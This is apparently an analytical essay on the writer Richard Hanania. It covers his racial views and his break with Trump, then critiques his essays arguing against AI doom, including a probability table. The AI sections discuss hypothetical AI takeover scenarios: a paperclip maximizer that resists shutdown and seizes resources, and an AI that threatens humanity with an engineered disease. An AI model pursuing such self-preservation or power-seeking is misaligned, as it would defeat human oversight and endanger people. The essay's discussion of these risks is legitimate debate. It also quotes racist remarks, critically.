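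Critics most often cite a newsletter essay from May 2023, three months before the disavowal. Hanania wrote that reducing crime would take a revolution in America's culture or form of government, and that the country needed "more policing, incarceration, and surveillance of black people". He added that black people would not appreciate it and white people did not have the stomach for it. Elon Musk called the essay "interesting". That month, the black district attorney of Manhattan charged a white man with killing a black subway passenger. In a tweet that Katz also cites, Hanania responded that "these people are animals", whether they bother subway passengers or wear suits.

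The statement on policing is hard to reconcile with what Hanania wrote in August. He called for surveillance of a race rather than of offenders or dangerous places, which is the kind of discrimination by group averages that he soon claimed to reject. His wording counts against the charitable reading that more policing would fall mainly on black neighborhoods because they have more crime. Cheney-Rice argued that Hanania had merely restated his old ideas about race in the respectable language of crime prevention.

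Hanania had been criticizing right-wing collectivism in his newsletter before anyone exposed his past writing, so he did not invent that position to save his career. He attributed his criticism partly to self-loathing about his past. Some conservatives accepted his account. The Washington Examiner's *The kids are alt-right* described him as a brilliant writer who had happily outgrown his youthful extremism.

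### The break with Trump

Hanania contributed to Project 2025 and voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The economist Scott Sumner says Hanania did so for policy reasons, while recognizing Trump's flaws. In April 2025, shortly after Trump announced sweeping tariffs on what he called "liberation day", Hanania published an essay explaining why his vote had been a mistake. He told the New York Times that "the resistance libs were mostly right about" Trump.

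He also published "The Based Ritual" that month. It includes an imaginary conversation in which young conservatives compete to make the most extreme remarks about race and gender. In October, after the press published leaked messages from a Young Republican group chat, Vox wrote that Hanania had anticipated their tone in the essay. He told Vanity Fair that parts of the right were moving toward "more open racism, more misogyny". That autumn, his columns for the British website UnHerd included "Why the Right turned on Indians" and "It's the Groypers' America now", about the followers of the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

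Some former allies turned against him, including Carlson, who called him "literally beneath contempt" in 2026. He also gained a more liberal audience and has written regularly for The Boston Globe since 2025. Some Globe readers objected because of his past, and in November 2025 the paper ran one of their letters under the headline "Hanania doesn't deserve a Globe byline".

On July 19, 2026, The Atlantic published "The Anti-Populist", a profile of Hanania by Gilad Edelman, a senior editor. It traces the break to his time among right-wing technology investors and executives. Before then, he had assumed that intelligent people on the right repeated conspiracy theories only to please their base, but he concluded that they believed them. He told Edelman that they had rejected the news media, scientific papers and every other institution, and that nobody, however smart, can understand the world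 that way.

This is a more interesting explanation than the tariffs, but it raises the question of why Hanania still voted for Trump in 2024, when distrust of scientists and the press was already a large part of Trump's movement. Sumner answers that Hanania was reacting to a real change, because the second term has been far more populist, corrupt and incompetent than the first.

Hanania told The Atlantic that he was still right-wing on most policy issues. He welcomed a Supreme Court ruling that struck down districts that states had drawn to give minority voters a majority. He advises Democrats to moderate on transgender issues. He has argued that it is ridiculous to call Jeffrey Epstein a pedophile, because his underage victims had passed puberty, and that a female teacher who has sex with a teenage boy has not raped him. When Governor Jared Polis of Colorado recommended Hanania as an interesting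 writer in December 2025, a Denver Post opinion column called Hanania a "sleazebag" and accused him of deliberately confusing the issue of statutory rape.

### The dispute reopens

Edelman's profile called Hanania a "former white supremacist", which revived the argument about whether he had changed. Two days later *Editor's Notes* replied that there was nothing "former" about it. In August, *You don't have to hand it to Richard Hanania* (Mathias, 2026) accused elite publications of rehabilitating him and accepting his story without checking it. Mathias thinks centrists are desperate for reasonable-looking conservatives because Trump has left so few.

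*Richard Hanania Doesn't Even Try to Hide His Male Supremacism* (Elrod 2026), which Liberal Currents published in September, shifts the focus from race to gender. Elrod says he believes in second chances but finds it unclear what Hanania is sorry for, apart from losing invitations and being fooled by Trump on tariffs. He argues that Hanania still holds illiberal views, especially about women, while The Atlantic, Vox, The Boston Globe and the Houston Chronicle continue to give him a platform.

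Mathias and Elrod are right that the break with Trump does not settle the question. Hanania objects to populism because it puts unfit people in power, and someone who still believed in a racial hierarchy could object to it for the same reason. His attacks on racism within the right are better evidence because they lost him allies. His politics have also clearly changed. Writing as Hoste, he wanted mass deportation and forced sterilization, but he now defends immigration and individual rights.

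It is much less clear that he has given up the belief behind Hoste's program, that races differ in inherited ability. In the 2023 essay, he argues that the causes of disparities don't matter and that trade benefits everyone even if groups differ, but he does not say that the belief was false. Critics who say he is the same as before overlook how his politics have changed, but he has not said that he now thinks the races are equal in ability, as readers might assume from the label "former white supremacist."

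Hanania responded to the profile in *Thoughts on Being Profiled in The Atlantic*, before Mathias and Elrod wrote. He thought Edelman had explained his ideas well and was right to separate the message from the messenger. He was pleased that Edelman had answered the right-wing charge that Hanania criticizes Trump's movement to win over the left, by pointing out that someone with that aim would not write as Hanania does about Epstein. Hanania conceded that he would oppose populism more effectively if he stopped showing contempt for Epstein's accusers, but said he cared too much about saying what he thinks people need to hear to stop.

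## How AI entered the writing, and the argument against AI doom

Hanania came to artificial intelligence later than to war or civil rights law, and with no training in it. His first substantial essay on the subject was *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* It mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and Tyler Cowen had recommended the essay by February 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023). Hanania called himself "a complete novice", said his confidence was low and asked readers to tell him where he was wrong. A little earlier, he had interviewed Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, about AI on his podcast.

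The essay is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Many researchers worry that a misaligned AI has a good chance of killing everyone, a view Hanania and other critics call AI doomerism. He first read advocates of this view around 2017, starting with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He felt dread for a few weeks, then went back to his life, still suspecting they were right.

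### Paperclips and the limits of intelligence

In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a paperclip company builds a machine far more intelligent than people and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine takes the order literally. It would have reason to kill humans, even without any hostility toward them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a machine can usually reach its goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls resources.

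Hanania's main objection was that intelligence has diminishing returns. Some problems, such as understanding that 5 × 5 = 25, are so easy that extra intelligence adds nothing. Others are so hard that it adds little. Someone with an IQ of 120 would have better ideas about how to bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubted that someone with an IQ of 160 would do better still. He argued that no amount of intelligence would make Xi Jinping resign and dream of playing football for the Kansas City Chiefs. He thought most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help much, and that people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow range of tasks that only some humans can do.

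Hanania considered taking over the world a very hard problem. Computers mastered chess by playing against themselves, which works because a simulated game of chess is the same as a real one. But a simulated world is only a model, and an AI could not check it against reality without already having some control over reality. Social systems also become complicated quickly, since three people at a party form three pairs but six form fifteen. He drew on subjects he knew better to support this, citing the poor record of COVID-19 models and his own book's case against the unitary actor model. An AI could instead improvise, outwitting opponents one step at a time, but each step would be harder than the last and would give humans and other AIs time to respond. He concluded that a really intelligent paperclip machine might recognize these obstacles and settle for making the company more efficient.

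Cowen largely agreed. He connected the argument to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

Hanania wrote in a follow-up post that the most important comments challenged his assumption that an AI would have to rise through ordinary politics, since it could instead kill everyone or threaten to. One reader imagined an AI that engineers a deadly disease along with a vaccine that blinds whoever takes it. This plan would require great skill in biology, but not a detailed model of the Senate or the Chinese politburo. The essay gives good reasons to think that governing the world is hard, but much weaker reasons to think that it would be hard to destroy.

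### Hanson and Pinker

Hanania then sought out people who had thought about the problem for longer. He had heard Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, on the podcast Bankless, and then learned that the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about it for about fifteen years. He invited both to the CSPI podcast, but only Hanson came. The episode, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), came out on March 13, 2023. Hanania published the transcript as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

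Hanson argued from history that any one innovation has usually had a modest effect, and that no single organization has grown so fast that it took over the world before others could react. Yudkowsky's scenario requires that a system do this and that its goals change radically along the way. Hanson pointed out that firms are already superintelligent in a sense. Walmart can do far more than any individual, and it improves itself, but slowly and in competition with everyone else.

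Hanania asked why programmers could not just tell an AI not to make us regret creating it. Hanson answered that a machine following that instruction literally might rearrange our brains so that we never regretted anything. But he thought this was a danger only if there were a single all-powerful machine, since a million similar AIs would limit what each could do.

Hanson put the chance that a sudden takeoff of this kind ends the world at less than 1%. That figure does not cover every way AI could go wrong. He also expects artificial life to rule the earth eventually, with values quite unlike ours.

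At about the same time, Hanania published an e-mail discussion with Steven Pinker as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. In it, he suggested that debates about *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from test scores, had led people to picture intelligence as a single scale running from animals through humans to machines. He said his conversations with Pinker and Hanson had changed his views "quite a bit". He acknowledged that he already happened to know two of the smartest critics of doomerism. His education in the subject therefore leaned to one side, although he said he would keep looking for doomers to talk to.

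### AI Doomerism as Science Fiction

Hanania collected these doubts into one argument in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. The essay probably dates from 2024, since it refers to the Pentagon's recent debunking of UFO reports, and the Pentagon published a long report of that kind in March that year. He wrote that he had always found the doomers' arguments somewhat compelling but felt they were wrong. He admitted this might be motivated reasoning, because he hated the idea of giving up his usual subjects for a narrow technical problem.

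He argued that the skeptics need only one of their arguments to be true. Suppose there are ten, each with a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are false is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one is true is about 0.89.

He then listed eight real arguments, with probabilities he said he had just made up. The last column shows the chance of doom left after each argument, which is the product of the chances that it and the arguments before it are false.

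| Argument | Chance it is true | Chance of doom remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence has massive diminishing returns | 25% | 75% |
| 2. Alignment will turn out to be fairly trivial | 30% | 53% |
| 3. An AI will seek power only if someone programs it to | 25% | 39% |
| 4. AI will be benevolent, perhaps because reason leads to morality | 10% | 35% |
| 5. AI will find it useful to negotiate with humans and keep them around | 10% | 32% |
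| 6. Powerful AIs will check and balance one another | 10% | 29% |
| 7. AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% | 19% |
| 8. People misunderstand intelligence, which is really a set of separate abilities | 35% | 12% |

Hanania then asked whether anyone could do anything about the remaining 12%. He put the chance that doom is unavoidable at 40%, and the chance that politics would block any solution also at 40%. Multiplying 12% by 0.6 twice gives about a 4% chance that AI would destroy humanity if people did nothing, but that they can prevent it. His estimate of the chance of extinction is still 12%, because everyone dies in the cases he removed.

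He reasons the same way about UFOs. For the stories of alien visits to be true, aliens must exist, want to come to Earth, be able to cross the universe, find the trip worthwhile, and be careless enough to keep appearing in blurry photographs. If any one of these claims is false, the stories are false.

### Problems with the calculation

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the arguments are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the chances of the others. Hanania conceded that they overlap. He suggested that argument 3 may just be part of argument 2, and that arguments 1 and 8 are similar. If argument 3 is part of argument 2, the chance that both are false is 70%, rather than the 53% that multiplication gives. Removing arguments 3 and 8 as duplicates raises the chance of doom from 12% to 25%.

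Hanania replied that there are more ways to split arguments than to combine them, so a longer list would make doomerism look worse. This is a mistake because, if alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, all the ways it might be easy share that 30%. Listing them separately may show that 30% was too low, but it does not create new reasons for safety. Hanania also expected that arguments he had not thought of would lower the 12% further, but he did not allow for unknown arguments that would raise it.

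Argument 7 is much weaker now than when he wrote, because AI research had not stalled by late 2026 and progress had sped up. It could still stop before AI becomes dangerous, but the 35% looks much too high. Lowering it to 10%, which is still generous, raises the chance of doom to 17%, and setting it to zero raises it to 19%.

The calculation also treats each argument, if true, as a guarantee of safety, but most would not guarantee it. Arguments 2, 4 and 7 come closest. If alignment is easy, developers can avoid the accidental disaster Hanania has in mind, although someone could still build a destructive AI on purpose. If AI is benevolent by nature, or never becomes powerful, the danger mostly disappears.

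Even if the other five arguments are correct, the risk is only partly reduced. If extra intelligence brings little advantage, a large number of AIs as capable as the best human experts could still be dangerous. If intelligence is a set of separate abilities, an AI might still excel at those needed to design a virus. Hanania credits argument 5 to the AI researcher Katja Grace and compares it to a deal humans might make with ants if the two could communicate. Such a deal would last only as long as the ants had something to offer. He acknowledges that rival AIs would create dangers as well as opportunities.

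Hanania supports argument 3 by quoting Pinker's remark that women are a highly intelligent life form that evolved without the urge to conquer. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself produces ambition. It does not answer Bostrom's argument, which Hanania had explained in his first essay, that power would help even a machine without ambition to make paperclips. Even if argument 3 is true, someone might program an AI to seek power.

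Pinker's views on AI are still in dispute. Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, and Alexander responded to his arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026). That November, Pinker returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026).

Partial protection is easy to add to the calculation. If an argument has a 25% chance of being true, and would prevent doom only half the time if true, the chance of doom falls by 12.5% rather than 25%. The next table shows how each of these corrections changes the result, with Hanania's other numbers unchanged.

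| Change | Chance of doom | Chance of doom that people could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 4% |
| Remove arguments 3 and 8 as duplicates | 25% | 9% |
| Assume that AI research does not stall | 19% | 7% |
| Make both of these changes | 38% | 14% |
| Assume that arguments 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 protect humanity only half the time | 23% | 8% |

A reader who thinks those five arguments give no protection and that research will not stall would get 63% from Hanania's own numbers. None of these figures is a good forecast, because he invented the probabilities they start from. A method that can turn the same guesses into 12% or 63% is of very little use for estimating the risk. The result depends mostly on the assumption that each argument is separate and sufficient, which Hanania partly gives up in the same essay.

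A reader objected below the essay that the same reasoning works in reverse, because AI might kill everyone in many ways and only one of them has to happen. With ten ways and a 20% chance of each, the formula gives an 89% chance of doom. Hanania's version has an advantage in that some of his arguments would rule out every one of these ways at once. If AI never becomes very capable, it does not matter how many disasters people can imagine. But some of the ways are separate. Making AI obedient would prevent an accidental catastrophe but leave a deliberate one possible.

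Hanania's best answer is that the side with an elaborate story has the burden of showing that it is plausible. People dismiss science fiction novels as forecasts without explaining exactly where each one goes wrong, and he thinks stories about alien intelligences, whether machines or beings from other planets, deserve the same skepticism. This argument works well against detailed scenarios such as the paperclip machine, but less well against the general worry that people may lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which does not depend on any particular scenario. The belief that people will keep control is also a prediction about a situation nobody has been in before.

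He is more persuasive in his narrower objection to people who think extinction is more likely than not, or even obvious, because of a few maxims such as "intelligent beings seek control over resources". Smart people disagree about nearly every step of the argument, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of the conclusion.

### What Hanania wants done about the risk

Hanania does not think 4% is low enough to ignore. He is glad that some people work on the problem, and he applauds doomers who take jobs as programmers and look for narrow technical fixes. He opposes those who lobby for government control of the industry.

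Hanania thinks AI will be enormously beneficial if it does not destroy us, because few technologies that people chose to use have left the world worse off in the long run. He therefore warns that frightening politicians and business leaders could delay a better future indefinitely, as he thinks fear held back nuclear power. He adds that slowing AI could also be an existential risk, if people remain too stupid to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

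Delaying AI has real drawbacks, and many writers on AI risk give them too little attention. But a country that regulated nuclear power too heavily can build reactors later, while nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. The record of technology is also less reassuring than Hanania suggests. People freely bought cigarettes and leaded gasoline, and governments had to limit the damage.

His preference for technical work over regulation also leaves open who would make companies use the fixes. If a safety method is expensive or slow, a company that skips it gains an advantage over its rivals. The public choice reasoning in his first book implies that AI companies would usually prevail over the public. That reasoning could also support his position, since it suggests the companies would shape any regulation to suit themselves. But it gives no reason to expect them to protect the public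 without regulation.

### Later writing and the Mechanize sponsorship

Hanania later defended his list against a committed opponent, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group. The episode, *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, dates from 2025 or later, since it introduces JD Vance as vice president. They spent more than twenty minutes on recent progress in AI, considered why no AI was yet a top blogger, and then went through all of the eight arguments except stagnation, which has no chapter of its own. They also discussed whether AI would take people's jobs, and "gradual disempowerment", the idea that humans might lose control little by little as machines take over more of what they do. Neither is among the eight arguments, which are about sudden or deliberate destruction.

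In April 2026 Hanania also wrote about AI as an everyday tool, in a Boston Globe column that he shared with subscribers as *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text* (Hanania 2026). The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle had said she used AI for research, transcription and testing her arguments, and critics had accused her of outsourcing her thinking. Hanania replied that their objections applied equally to other technology that everyone accepts. He went further than McArdle and argued that writers may let AI compose their text as long as they disclose it. He had used it only to check the column's spelling and grammar, partly because the Globe's rules forbade more and partly because he thought he wrote fast and well enough without it.

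The column fits his earlier belief that people generally benefit from the technologies they choose to use. It does not show whether he has become more or less worried about extinction. He does not appear to have publicly revised the 12% and 4% estimates, even though one of the two arguments he weighted most heavily was that research would stall.

Mechanize, an AI company, has begun to sponsor Hanania's newsletter. In September 2026, *The Snowflake Fascists of the Authoritarian Right* (Hanania 2026), a post about the right's sense of victimhood, carried a Mechanize recruitment advertisement. The advertisement called alignment "perhaps the most important issue of our time" and offered software engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000. Another Mechanize advertisement, in Hanania's November links post, didn't mention alignment and promised a part in creating "the most exciting technology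 of our time". Both quotations are advertising copy, so they aren't evidence of what Hanania thinks.

In November 2025 Mechanize published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to critics who say that the company's work will destroy the world. Barnett and colleagues complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to. Mechanize was founded in 2025, so its money cannot explain the skepticism that Hanania first expressed in early 2023. But the company does give him a financial tie to one side of the debate, which readers should know about when he writes on AI risk or regulation.
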